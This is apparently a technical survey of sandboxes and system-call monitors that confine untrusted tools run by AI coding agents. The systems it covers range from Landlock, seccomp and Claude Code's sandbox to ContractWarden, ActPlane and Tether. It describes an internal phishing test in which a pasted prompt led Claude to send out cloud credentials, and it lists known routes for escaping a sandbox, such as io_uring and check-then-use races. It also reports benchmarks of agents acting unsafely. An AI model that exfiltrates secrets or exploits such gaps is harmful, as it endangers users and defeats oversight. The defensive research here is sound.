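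The sandbox blocks the unknown host, but it also blocks the package host, which the benign patch checker needs. The developer can install the missing libraries beforehand or route the tool's requests through a proxy outside the sandbox.

The policy does not stop the patch checker from weakening one of the project's tests, and it does not limit memory. The "no network" rule stops the tool from opening its own connections, but data the tool reads can still leave the machine. The tool's report goes to the model through the standard streams, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, the agent program sends the report there. If the tool put the text of a password file from the project in the report, that text would be sent too.

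### Seatbelt on macOS

A Seatbelt profile is a text that lists operations to allow or deny, such as reading files beneath a path or opening an outgoing connection. The macOS kernel enforces the profile on the process and its children. The profile for the patch checker would deny everything by default, including network access, then allow reading the system libraries and writing to the project.

A Seatbelt profile can allow access to the project folder and still deny access to one file in it, which Landlock's rules can't do. However, Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, the command that applies a profile, and publishes no full reference for the profile language. A product that uses `sandbox-exec` therefore depends on an interface that Apple may change.

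### What the newest Landlock covers

The protection that a Landlock policy gives depends on the kernel. Salaün's documentation of October 2026 covers 12 versions of Landlock's interface. The main additions are:

| Interface version | Linux release | What a policy can newly restrict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, creating, deleting and executing files |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP connections, by port number |
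| 6 | 6.12 | Signals to other processes, and UNIX sockets without a file path |
| 9 | 7.1 | UNIX sockets with a file path |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP traffic, by port number |
| 12 | Probably 7.4 | Administrator privileges, and namespaces, which give a process its own view of the system |

Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Landlock's version 12 rules are not in the summary of its changes for that release (Salaün, 2026, *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*), so they probably belong to Linux 7.4. Torvalds announced the second test release of Linux 7.4 on 8 November (Torvalds, 2026, *Linux 7.4-rc2*).

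Landlock can add a restriction only where the kernel has a suitable hook. Many background services on a developer's machine accept requests through UNIX sockets with file paths, and a sandboxed tool that connects to one may be able to have the service do something the tool itself cannot. Landlock had no rule for these connections until 2026, and the rule needed a new kernel hook, according to Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*. On older kernels, the launcher has to hide those sockets some other way.

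A launcher also needs a plan for kernels that don't support all of its rules. Salaün advises application developers to enforce whatever the running kernel supports, and in the sample code a program continues if Landlock is missing altogether. This is sensible for a trusted program, where partial protection against its own bugs is better than none, but risky for a launcher of untrusted tools, because the user may believe that a tool is confined when it isn't. Such a launcher should refuse to start the tool, or at least state which restrictions are absent.

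### Actions without a rule

Even the newest Landlock cannot restrict some actions on files. According to its documentation, these include reading a file's size and dates, changing its owner and changing its permission bits. The patch checker could not open the developer's key, but it could find out that the key exists and change who else may read it. Seccomp is only a partial remedy, because a filter can block all changes to permission bits but cannot make an exception for the project folder, whose path is again behind a pointer. A legitimate build often needs to make a file executable, so a complete ban may break it.

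Landlock's network rules specify port numbers, not hosts. A rule that allows port 443, which almost all websites use, allows connections to any host on that port. The TCP rules also don't cover less common protocols such as SCTP. To block all direct network access, a launcher should therefore use seccomp to refuse the sockets, as in the policy above, and not rely on port rules alone.

Neither mechanism limits how much memory or processor time a tool uses. Linux has a separate feature for this, control groups, which containers use.

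Seccomp also can't selectively block operations requested through io_uring, a Linux interface for asynchronous input and output. Normally a process makes one system call for each operation. With io_uring, it writes requests to a queue in memory shared with the kernel, which carries them out. A seccomp filter runs when the process sets up the queue or alerts the kernel to new requests, but not for each request. The standard remedy is to disable io_uring, either for one process by having the filter refuse `io_uring_setup`, or for the whole machine through a kernel setting. Many programs that use io_uring for speed can fall back on ordinary calls. Landlock's file rules still apply to queued requests, because opening a file through io_uring reaches the same hook as opening it with an ordinary call.

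All these restrictions also depend on the kernel that enforces them. Landlock is small enough to test thoroughly, and Salaün reports that tests cover 91.6% of its 2,571 lines. But a flaw elsewhere in the kernel can let a tool escape, and Linux 7.3 contains 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers. Still, Anthropic says that seccomp and the other established isolation layers in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself.

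### Claude Code and the approval prompt

When Anthropic released Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval for each write, shell command or network connection. Users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, so most of the interruptions didn't change what the agent did. Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since most of a coding agent's requests are presumably harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

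Anthropic then added a sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap is a launcher that uses namespaces to build a restricted view of the file system. By default, the agent's commands can read files and can write inside the workspace, but have no network access. Commands that stay within these limits run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer prompts in internal use. This figure measures convenience rather than how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, although a person who sees fewer prompts may well read them more carefully.

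A phishing exercise inside Anthropic better illustrates why a boundary is needed. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, safeguards that check for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network and file access could have stopped it. The sandbox's default rules allow reading, so the network limit would have to stop the attack alone unless the user adds a rule that makes the credentials unreadable.

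The sandbox runtime is open source and can confine other programs, including MCP servers. Its limits also cover any scripts and subprocesses that a command starts. The only route to the internet is a UNIX socket to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the domain and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic argues that limits on both network and file access are necessary. A misled agent can send out keys if the network is open, or use unrestricted file access to tamper with the system, escape the sandbox and reach the network.

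Claude Code uses the runtime for its shell tool. To confine a separate tool server, such as the patch checker's, a user has to start that server through the runtime too.

The kernel never lifts these restrictions from a process that has them, but a launcher outside the sandbox decides whether to apply them to each new command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead the launcher to run a command without them.

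### Codex and Sandlock

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, combines more of these mechanisms. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, describe its design as part of their work translating the program from Rust to Python at the bank JP Morgan. Codex has three sandbox modes:

- read-only, which is the default;
- workspace-write, which also allows writing in the project directory;
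- full access, which has no restrictions and which the user must choose explicitly.

On macOS, Codex generates a Seatbelt profile from the chosen policy. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap to build the view of the file system, Landlock to control access to files, and seccomp to filter system calls. These overlap, so a mistake in the file system view does not necessarily expose a file that Landlock also protects. On Windows, Codex uses process tokens with reduced rights. Before a command reaches the sandbox, Codex checks it against a set of rules and then gets approval from the user or an automated reviewer. A user's approval also covers equivalent commands for the rest of the turn.

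The patch checker would need workspace-write mode, since it has to apply the patch. In read-only mode it would fail at that step.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox for the short commands that coding agents run many times a minute. The sandbox needs neither administrative rights nor a container image. Wang and Zheng assume that the confined program may run an attacker's code, but they trust the kernel, the agent program and Sandlock's supervisor, a process outside the sandbox.

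Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where it can be decided reliably. If a rule can be decided before the tool starts, Sandlock puts it in the kernel. Landlock handles readable and writable paths, TCP ports, signals and some UNIX sockets, and seccomp blocks system calls that Landlock has no equivalent for. Sandlock requires at least version 6 of Landlock's interface, introduced in Linux 6.12. It refuses to run on older kernels, whereas a best-effort launcher may silently apply a weaker policy and give users false confidence.

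A user can also divide a task into stages, each with its own policy, and connect them with pipes. One stage might read private data without network access, while another has network access but receives only what the first passes on. This suits work on untrusted text better than a single sandbox, because a process with private data, hostile text and network access could leak the data. The kernel does not inspect the content that the first stage writes to the pipe, so that content needs to be checked there.

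Some rules depend on a value known only when the tool makes a system call, such as the host it is connecting to. Landlock can't express these rules and a seccomp filter can't read the value, so the filter passes those calls to the supervisor through user notification. If the supervisor can't rule out the value changing after the check, Sandlock refuses the call.

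## Intercepting system calls with a programmable monitor

A monitor, such as Sandlock's supervisor, is a separate program that decides how to handle an unmodified tool's system calls while the tool runs. The patch checker needs a monitor when it connects to the package host, because neither Landlock nor a seccomp filter can distinguish between hosts. A monitor can read the destination from the tool's memory, ask a person, or apply rules that change during the task. The main difficulty is that the tool's memory may change between the monitor's check and the kernel's action.

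### Janus and the browser's helpers

In the 1990s, web browsers passed documents and videos to helper applications, such as the PostScript viewer ghostscript. These large existing programs processed strangers' files with all the user's rights, much as agent tools do today. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) decided that rewriting them all securely would be far too much work. They instead built Janus, which controls a helper's system calls from another process without changing the helper's code.

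Janus uses a debugging facility in Solaris, a Unix system. When the helper makes one of the selected system calls, the kernel suspends it and wakes Janus, which reads the arguments and consults its policy. Janus lets the call proceed if the policy explicitly allows it and otherwise makes it fail. If the helper starts a child process, Janus makes a copy of itself to trace the child.

Janus checks only some system calls. A Unix program first obtains a file with `open`, which returns a number called a descriptor, and then uses the descriptor to read or write. Janus checks `open` but not `read` or `write`, because they work only on files the process has already obtained.

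Five viewers and two command shells ran under Janus without changes, which is good evidence of compatibility. The security testing, however, consisted of simple sanity checks, and Goldberg and colleagues asked outside experts to review the code. Refusing calls also caused an unexpected problem, because Solaris could report a refused call only as "interrupted", which prompts some programs to try again. Janus therefore killed any program that received 100 identical refusals in a row.

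### Five ways to intercept

Process tracing is one of five main ways to intercept an existing program's actions. The last two in the table are newer Linux features.

| Technique | Who decides | What the decider can read | Can it stop the action first? | What falls outside its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library preloading | Replacement library code inside the tool's process | The function called and all its arguments | Yes, if the tool uses the library | Programs that call the kernel directly |
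| Process tracing | A separate process with a debugger's access | The call, its arguments and the tool's memory | Yes, if the interface can cancel a call | Processes that the monitor isn't attached to |
| Binary rewriting | Code inserted into the tool's instructions | Anything in the tool's process | Yes, where the rewriter has inserted a check | Code that the rewriter can't handle |
| Seccomp user notification | A separate supervisor process | The call, its arguments and the tool's memory | Yes, but one kind of reply reopens the gap between check and action | Calls the filter doesn't select, and operations queued through io_uring |
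| BPF programs on security hooks | A small program inside the kernel | The actual file, process or connection | Yes | Actions without a suitable hook |

Most programs reach the kernel through wrapper functions in a shared library. With library preloading, the launcher replaces these functions with versions that include checks. Jain and Sekar (2000), in *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, call this easy and very efficient but unsuitable for security, because a program can make a system call without the wrapper. Even a harmless program bypasses the checks if it contains its own copy of the library code. Preloading is still useful for a cooperative tool, for instance to direct its network traffic to a proxy.

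In 1996, many systems' versions of `ptrace`, the process-tracing call that Linux also uses, could trace only all system calls or none, and could cancel a call only by killing the process. On current Linux, a seccomp filter can select which calls a tracer receives, and the tracer can cancel a call by changing its number to -1. If no tracer is present, a selected call fails. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns against giving the tool access to `ptrace` without extreme care, because the kernel does not run the filter again after a tracer has handled a call.

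Binary rewriting replaces or surrounds the tool's machine instructions with checks. If this changes the file on disk, the tool is no longer unmodified in the sense used here, though some systems translate the code in memory as it runs, without changing the file. Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004) write in *Ostia* that software techniques of this kind are very flexible and need no kernel changes. But they often work only for particular processors or programming interfaces, and because they are complex, they provide less assurance than the hardware protection that separates processes. The checks also share memory with the code they restrict, so the rewriter has to protect the checks from that code.

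BPF programs in the kernel can do more than seccomp filters. The kernel verifies that a program is safe to run before loading it, and the program can keep records between events. A program attached to a Linux Security Modules hook, the kind Landlock uses, can refuse an action. If it is attached to a tracepoint, a place in the kernel meant for observation, it can't cancel the event through its return value. Loading these programs normally requires administrative rights, so a user can't set up this kind of monitor as freely as a Landlock sandbox.

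### Systrace and recorded policies

Systrace, which Provos (2003) presented in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, divides the monitor into two parts. A small component in the kernel immediately allows or refuses calls whose arguments don't affect the decision. For any other call, the kernel suspends the process and passes the decision to a background program, the policy daemon. If the daemon stops unexpectedly, the kernel ends every process the daemon was monitoring, so a crash cannot leave a tool running without its restrictions.

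A Systrace policy for the patch checker might include these rules:

```
native-fsread:  filename match "/usr/*" then permit
native-fsread:  filename match "/home/dev/webshop/*" then permit
native-fswrite: filename match "/home/dev/webshop/*" then permit
native-connect: sockaddr eq "inet-[192.0.2.7]:443" then permit
```

Here 192.0.2.7 stands for the package host. The last rule contains an address instead of a domain name because the tool looks up the name first and passes only the address to `connect`. Since many websites can share one address, the rule may allow connections to sites its author didn't intend.

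Systrace can draft a policy by running a program and recording what it does. Some recorded rules need editing by hand, for example if the program gives its temporary files random names. Once the policy is in use, Systrace can ask the user about any call that no rule covers, or refuse it automatically. The hosting company monkey.org used Systrace to confine more than 200 users, with separate policies for about 250 programs. On average, a policy allowed 71 of the several hundred system calls that a Unix system usually offers.

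That substantial deployment shows that ordinary programs can work under detailed rules. But the recording method relies on the program being benign and receiving only harmless data during training. If the patch checker read the developer's private key during the recorded run, Systrace would write a rule permitting it. A policy recorded from a stranger's tool is therefore at best a draft that somebody has to review.

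In 2015, the developers of OpenBSD, one of the systems that Systrace ran on, judged it more harshly, finding it hard to use intelligently. They counted only one success in their own system, a sandbox that lasted ten years and confined the part of the remote-login program OpenSSH that runs before the user logs in.

### The gap between check and use

Suppose a monitor reads the destination in the patch checker's memory, recognizes the package host and approves the connection. The kernel then reads the destination from the same memory. If another thread has changed it in the meantime, the kernel connects to a host that the monitor never approved. A file name can also stay the same while somebody changes a link along the path after the monitor approves it, so that it leads to a different file. Both are time-of-check to time-of-use problems.

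A monitor's check is sound only if the kernel acts on the same data that the monitor checked. Suspending the thread that made the call doesn't guarantee this, because other threads and processes that share its memory keep running and can still change that data. A faster monitor only shortens the time in which they can do so.

A seccomp filter follows this rule by checking only the numbers that the kernel has already received. A monitor that must check more than numbers can try to keep the data from changing after the check. The later version of Janus copies the arguments into kernel memory and makes the kernel use that copy. The tool then can't change the text of a file name, but it can still change the symbolic links in the path. Systrace therefore resolves the links first, replaces the file name with the resolved path in a buffer that the tool can't change, and stops the kernel from following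 any more links.

Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, found flaws of this type in three such systems, including Systrace, although Provos had considered the problem solved. The flaws could give a program extra privileges or keep its actions out of the audit log. The rule has to hold for every argument of every call. OpenBSD's criticism of Systrace mentions a particularly difficult case, in which a call's arguments point to data that contains further pointers. Copying the first layer of data doesn't help if the kernel later reads the second layer from the tool's memory.

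Races are only one of five kinds of mistake in Garfinkel (2003), *Traps and Pitfalls*, which draws on several rewrites of Janus. The others are:

- duplicating the operating system's records or logic incorrectly;
- overlooking indirect ways to reach a resource;
- allowing an unsafe selection of calls from a complex interface;
- ignoring the side effects of refusing a call.

Garfinkel describes a mistake in how Janus kept its own record of each network socket's protocol. Programs can duplicate descriptors in several ways, and Janus didn't track all of them, so its record could differ from the kernel's. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and several other people had read it, but the mistake survived for years. It was better for Janus to query the kernel for the protocol when needed. File names caused similar trouble, since the same path can lead to different files for the monitor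 and the tool. Janus eventually had the kernel resolve each name as it would for the tool.

Indirect access through a background service is harder to prevent, because the monitor can only block the tool from contacting the service. The policy's author has to know what each reachable service will do on request.

### Letting the monitor do the work

Ostia, the successor to Janus, avoids the gap by changing who performs the action. In the older design the monitor answers "allow" or "deny" and the kernel then carries out the tool's own call. Garfinkel and colleagues call this filtering and contrast it with delegation, in which a trusted program obtains the resource for the tool. They call that program an agent, but "broker" avoids confusion with AI agents. In Ostia, opening a file works like this:

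1. The kernel blocks the tool from opening any file directly.
2. A small library in the tool's process turns the attempt into a request to the broker.
3. The broker checks the request against the policy and, if the policy permits it, opens the file itself.
4. The broker passes the open file's descriptor back to the tool, which can then read or write as usual.

The broker opens the file using its own copy of the request, so later changes to the tool's memory have no effect. It still has to handle links carefully, but it controls each step from the check to the opening of the file. The tool's code does not change, and `read` and `write` don't pass through the broker.

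Ostia's security doesn't depend on its library, which is there only for compatibility. If a tool bypasses the library, the kernel refuses the tool's call, whereas with library preloading, which looks similar, the kernel will carry it out. Garfinkel and colleagues needed just 200 lines of kernel code to block these calls, so most of the broker's complexity stays in an ordinary process, where bugs are easier to find and don't directly endanger the kernel.

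The other sound approach is to check later, inside the kernel. Landlock's hooks already do this, without reading the tool's memory a second time. A BPF program on the same kind of hook can apply rules written for a single task, but it must decide immediately, using only information loaded earlier or recorded by the program itself. A broker is better for decisions that need a person's answer or a language model's judgement.

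### What Linux's manual says about user notification

Seccomp user notification looks like a ready-made interface for such a monitor. When a filter selects a call, the kernel suspends the thread and sends the supervisor the call's number and arguments. The supervisor can also read the tool's memory to find out, say, which file the tool wants to open. It then has four possible replies:

| Reply | What the kernel does | Does the gap remain? |
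|---|---|---|
| An error | Skips the call and reports failure | No |
| A result | Skips the call and returns the supervisor's value | No, if the supervisor acted on its own copy |
| An open file or connection | Skips the call and gives the tool the supervisor's descriptor | No, if the supervisor acted on its own copy |
| "Continue" | Carries out the tool's original call | Yes, the kernel reads the tool's memory again |

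The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* says that the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy", and gives the "continue" reply as the main reason. Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added this warning to *seccomp_unotify.2* after a report by Jann Horn of Google. The mechanism is intended to help a process that has too few rights, such as a container that needs its manager to make a file system available. The manual accepts "continue" only if the supervisor is sure that the kernel or another mechanism would block the call after a harmful change to its arguments.

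The kernel's seccomp documentation seems more permissive. According to it, a monitor should copy all the arguments from the tool's memory into its own before making a policy decision. This ensures that the monitor checks one consistent set of values. But if it then replies "continue", the kernel reads the arguments from the tool's memory again, so the copy doesn't protect against changes made in the meantime.

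The manual's prohibition is broader than its reason justifies. A supervisor that refuses a call, or performs it from its own copy of the arguments and returns the result, follows the same rule as Ostia's broker. Linux 5.9 made this easier by letting the supervisor add an open file to the tool's descriptors, and since Linux 5.14 it can do so and answer the call in a single step. Some agent sandboxes use user notification for security, including Sandlock and the monitor in *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), which is built for Linux 5.14 or newer. Buyers of such products should check whether the supervisor answers approved calls with "continue". If it does, another mechanism has to enforce the same limit. A Landlock rule can do this for file paths but not for individual hosts.

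It is also hard to write a supervisor that performs calls for a tool correctly. A signal can interrupt the suspended call, and the tool may then reuse the memory that the supervisor is about to read. So after reading the memory, and before using what it read, the supervisor must check that the call is still waiting. A mistake in the supervisor matters more than one in a simple filter, because the supervisor acts with its own rights, which usually exceed the tool's. The filter must also prevent the tool from installing another filter whose result would take precedence over the notification.

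### ClawLess: from a formal model to system calls

*ClawLess* assumes that an agent will eventually become malicious. It describes the system in terms of entities, such as files, processes and sockets, and three scopes: downloaded scripts in an inner sandbox, the agent, and the monitor. Each scope has some of five permissions for each entity: Read, Write, Append, Visible and NoExecute. Visible lets the agent refer to an entity, such as a password file, without seeing its content.

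NoExecute is a prohibition, which seems odd in a list of permissions. The reason is that more trusted scopes should be more careful about what they run. Writing the permission in the negative lets the model state one rule for everything, where P(e, s) is the set of permissions that scope s has on entity e:

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

A downloaded script can never have a permission that the agent lacks. An agent with NoExecute on all scripts has to run them in the inner sandbox. Rules can also depend on the order of events. For example, one rule allows the agent to use the network until it reads a sensitive file, then forbids it to write to any outgoing connection.

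A solver checks whether a proposed configuration satisfies these rules, and a compiler translates the result into rules about system calls. The translation has to cover calls that look different but have the same effect. For example, `sendfile` copies data directly from a file to a connection, so it requires Read on the file and Write on the connection.

ClawLess enforces the rules with two mechanisms. The agent runs on a user-space kernel such as gVisor, which answers its system calls in place of the host's kernel. A BPF program attaches to the tracepoint at the start of each system call, looks up the call's number and passes control to a handler for that call. Administrators can replace a handler while the system is running.

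Using a tracepoint weakens the design. A BPF program there can't refuse a call through its return value, and *ClawLess* doesn't explain how a failed check stops the action. The tracepoint also runs before the kernel has copied a file name from the agent's memory, so the name could change between the check and its use. For `read`, the example handler looks up the file's path in a separate table of descriptors that copies the kernel's records. Garfinkel's experience with Janus showed how easily such copies become incorrect. It is also unclear which calls the BPF program would observe, because a user-space kernel sits between the agent and the host, and the host mostly receives that kernel's calls instead of the agent's.

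*ClawLess* supports the claim that one can write precise rules for agents at this level, but it reports no experiments and doesn't yet show that the rules are enforced. Its solver can establish that a configuration agrees with the written policy, which helps find mistakes before an agent starts, but not that the compiler and handlers enforce that configuration.

### ContractWarden: files that a person has marked

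Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, use a much smaller policy language and check further inside the kernel. Before a task starts, a person gives each listed file or directory one of three marks:

- "allow" adds no restriction;
- "deny" blocks opening, creating, shortening, deleting or renaming it;
- "no_egress" allows local access, but any process that reads the data loses its access to the network.

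A language model may suggest the marks, but a person has to confirm every one. The launcher then creates a process that waits at a gate. A daemon with administrative rights identifies the process, installs the rules and reads them back to check that they are in place. The launcher opens the gate and lets the untrusted code run only after every step has succeeded.

BPF programs attached to Linux Security Modules hooks enforce the rules. They identify a file by its storage device and inode number, not its path, so a tool can't avoid a rule by using another name for the file. They block a forbidden operation before the file changes or the data leaves. They check network access when a process creates a socket, when it connects and each time it sends data. The check on each send is necessary because a tool might open a connection before it reads the marked file.

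The "no_egress" restriction also spreads. If a restricted process writes a file, any process under ContractWarden's control that later reads the file becomes restricted too. The restriction also passes to child processes and through pipes and supported UNIX sockets. A tool cannot remove it. ContractWarden tracks whole files and processes rather than the data in them, so it may restrict a process that received nothing sensitive.

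Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden on 19 security properties, 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. They judged success by the system call's return value and by what happened to the file or connection, which is better evidence than a log entry. In one test, a process with an open connection could send data before reading a marked file but not afterwards. Other tests covered renamed files, data passed through an intermediary and six kinds of faulty setup. ActPlane, a related system with a broader policy language, passed nine of the 19. However, Cui and colleagues ran it only once per property, and the tests came from ContractWarden's own threat model.

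These were small test programs, not working agents, and "no_egress" might be too restrictive for a real agent. Suppose the developer puts this mark on a password file in the patch checker's project. If the checker reads the file, it can no longer download libraries, because ContractWarden has no list of approved hosts. The restriction would also pass through the pipe that carries the checker's report. If ContractWarden also controls the agent program, that program could then no longer reach a model on a provider's servers. This would close the leak through the report described in the previous section, but it would also stop the agent. A user could avoid this by using a local model or by keeping the passwords where the checker has no reason to read them.

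ContractWarden protects only the files that someone has listed, so the private key stays readable if it is left off the list. Landlock is safer here because it denies access by default. Cui and colleagues suggest using Landlock or a container for the outer limits and ContractWarden for the marked files inside them. The prototype also does not cover directories nested more than 32 levels deep or some kinds of communication between processes.

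Neither layer can check whether a permitted change, such as an edit to one of the project's tests, is right for the task. Provos had noted that system calls reveal little about what is going on inside a program.

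## Decisions that depend on the task or on earlier events

The patch checker needs to contact the package host, and it may also need to read the project's password file, for instance if a test logs in to a database. But if it contacts the host after reading the file, it could send the passwords in its request. Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on the user's task. An agent that changes the shell's startup file is doing its job if the user asked for a new search path, but not if the user asked for a better README. A rule about a single action can't make either distinction, so the monitor needs a record of earlier events in the first case and a description of the task in the second.

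### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program before a forbidden one. Most operating-system controls work this way. The answer is safety properties at most, meaning policies that rule out some bad event. Three limits on the monitor lead to this result:

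- It sees only the run in front of it, so the policy must judge each run by itself.
- It can't see the future, so it must stop a run that is already bad, even if later steps would have put things right.
- It can reject a run only after a finite number of steps.

A violation of a safety property therefore becomes final at some definite step. Let P(σ) mean that the run σ is acceptable, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. Then P is a safety property if

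not P(σ) ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, not P(σ[..i]τ)

"The patch checker never opens the private key" is a safety property, but "the patch checker eventually returns a report" is not, because the checker could still return one no matter how long it has already taken. Adding a 60-second deadline makes it a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the checker.

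A monitor also cannot enforce information-flow policies exactly, but for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only what the program did send. It can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, but that rule will also stop some harmless runs.

### A rule with two states

"After reading the secret, no network sending" is a stricter rule of this kind. Schneider describes such rules as automata, simple machines that change state as events occur. This one needs two states:

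| State | Program reads the secret | Program sends to the network | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (the starting state) | Allow, change to "exposed" | Allow | Allow |
| Exposed | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

Suppose the patch checker downloads a library, reads the password file, runs some tests and then tries to download a second library. The monitor allows the first download because the state is still "clean". Reading the passwords changes the state to "exposed" and the tests don't affect it, so the monitor refuses the second download. A fixed list of permitted hosts would allow both downloads or neither. ContractWarden's "no_egress" mark, described in the previous section, works like this automaton, except that the exposed state also spreads to other processes.

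The monitor refuses the second download even if the request contains nothing secret. The rule can also miss leaks if its definition of "sends" leaves out any of the ways a program can send a message. There may be many, some of them obscure, including connections that are already open and the checker's report to the model.

Several small automata can run side by side, and the monitor blocks a step if any of them rejects it. A user can therefore build a complicated policy from rules that are each easy to check.

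### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker examined monitors that can do more than stop a program. Their "edit automaton" can suppress an action or insert one of its own. It can therefore hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had succeeded, then carry them out only once the series proves acceptable. Databases treat transactions in a similar way.

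Suppose every change to a project must eventually be followed by a successful test run. A halting monitor can't enforce this. If it stops the program right after a change, it leaves an untested change in the project, even though the next step might have been a successful test run. An edit automaton can enforce the requirement by withholding changes from the project until the tests pass, even if that means the changes are never applied.

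Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce renewal properties if an algorithm can decide whether a finite run is acceptable and if doing nothing is allowed. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are rules about transactions. A rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed is not a renewal property if a program can hold two resources at once, because the program may always open a new one before closing the previous one.

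The proof assumes that the monitor can imitate the effect of an action it has suppressed, but it often can't when that effect is outside the computer. For example, a monitor can't wait to see what a program does with the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. Some actions also have a different effect if they happen later, and others need a secret key that the monitor doesn't have.

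### ActPlane: labels that follow the data

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents and found 1,361 rules. Of these, 16% depended on the order of events (for example, "run tests before committing") or the movement of data. Most projects (81%) had at least one such rule. Knowledge of the project or the current task, such as which command runs the tests, was needed to make sense of 95% of these rules.

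The agent usually has this knowledge, so ActPlane lets it turn the instructions into precise rules, which BPF programs in the kernel then enforce. Two rules for the web shop project might look like this in outline:

```
source AGENT  = exec "claude"
source SECRET = file "/home/dev/webshop/passwords.txt"

rule keep-passwords-here:
  block connect "*" if SECRET
  because "This process has read the password file."

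rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0 since write "src/**"
  because "Run npm test before you commit."
```

The second rule stops a commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to the source code. A halting monitor can enforce this rule, but the rule doesn't guarantee that anybody will ever test a change.

The first rule relies on labels. ActPlane labels the password file SECRET and gives the same label to any process that reads it. Like ContractWarden's mark, the label spreads through files and child processes. Labels accumulate and don't disappear by themselves, so a long session can end up with restrictions on almost everything. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process when this happens.

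A rule can have three effects. "Block" refuses the action before it happens, "notify" only sends the agent a message, and "kill" ends the process after the action. "Kill" is therefore a poor choice for irreversible actions, such as sending a password.

An agent that writes its own rules could write useless ones. ActPlane lets an agent add restrictions but not weaken any that a trusted process loaded before the agent started. Only those earlier rules protect against a hostile agent or tool. The agent's own rules help it follow its instructions.

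### Does feedback help?

When ActPlane refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason written in the rule, whereas most sandboxes return only "permission denied". Zheng and colleagues tested the difference with 38 rules from real projects. For each rule they used five recordings of coding work, two that obeyed it and three that broke it in a direct tool call, inside a script, or behind a file that looked harmless. An agent continued the work for up to five steps after the recording ended.

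With ActPlane, 75.8% of the 190 cases ended correctly, compared with between 45.3% and 48.9% for three defences that check tool calls. Those three caught almost none of the hidden violations. Without the explanations, ActPlane's result fell to 53.7%.

This comparison reflects the agent's behavior more than the enforcement, because a violation counted as correctly handled only if the agent then complied. The kernel detected 77.2% of violations with explanations and 75.4% without them. The agent complied after 97.7% of detections when it received the reason, but after only 31.4% when it didn't. A malicious tool would ignore the reason, so the detection rate is more relevant to containment. Many of the misses came from rules that a model had translated too narrowly, and one round of corrections raised detection to 94.7%.

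Explanations can also mislead. In the 76 cases with no rule violation, ActPlane wrongly disrupted the work 18 times when it gave explanations and once when it didn't. Rules that were too broad caused nearly all of the 18 disruptions.

A second test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that call for something unsafe, such as copying out credentials or wiping system settings. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these unsafe actions before they did harm. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it. A model wrote each task's policy from the task description alone, and those descriptions often named the files and commands to forbid. Nobody will write such a description of what a malicious patch checker secretly does, so the test doesn't measure how well policies written this way would contain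 one.

### Tether: trying a command in a temporary copy

ActPlane acts while a command is running, so a refusal can leave the work half done. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, avoid this for files by first running each of an agent's shell commands in a temporary copy. Security researchers proposed similar schemes for untrusted programs as early as 2003. Tether works as follows:

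1. It places an empty layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but anything it writes goes into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each network request.
3. It translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as copying a file or uploading it.
4. It checks these actions against the policy and against labels on the files.
5. If the policy allows all of them, it applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

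Suppose an agent uploads a status report, copies the company's confidential inventory into it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows only the first upload, because the copy passed the inventory's label to the report. The label would also reach the report through any number of intermediate copies.

A monitor that keeps only a log of past events would need a separate rule for each possible chain of copies. Sistla and colleagues calculate that m ways of copying a file and chains of up to k copies give m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. With three ways of copying and chains of up to four copies, there are 120 patterns.

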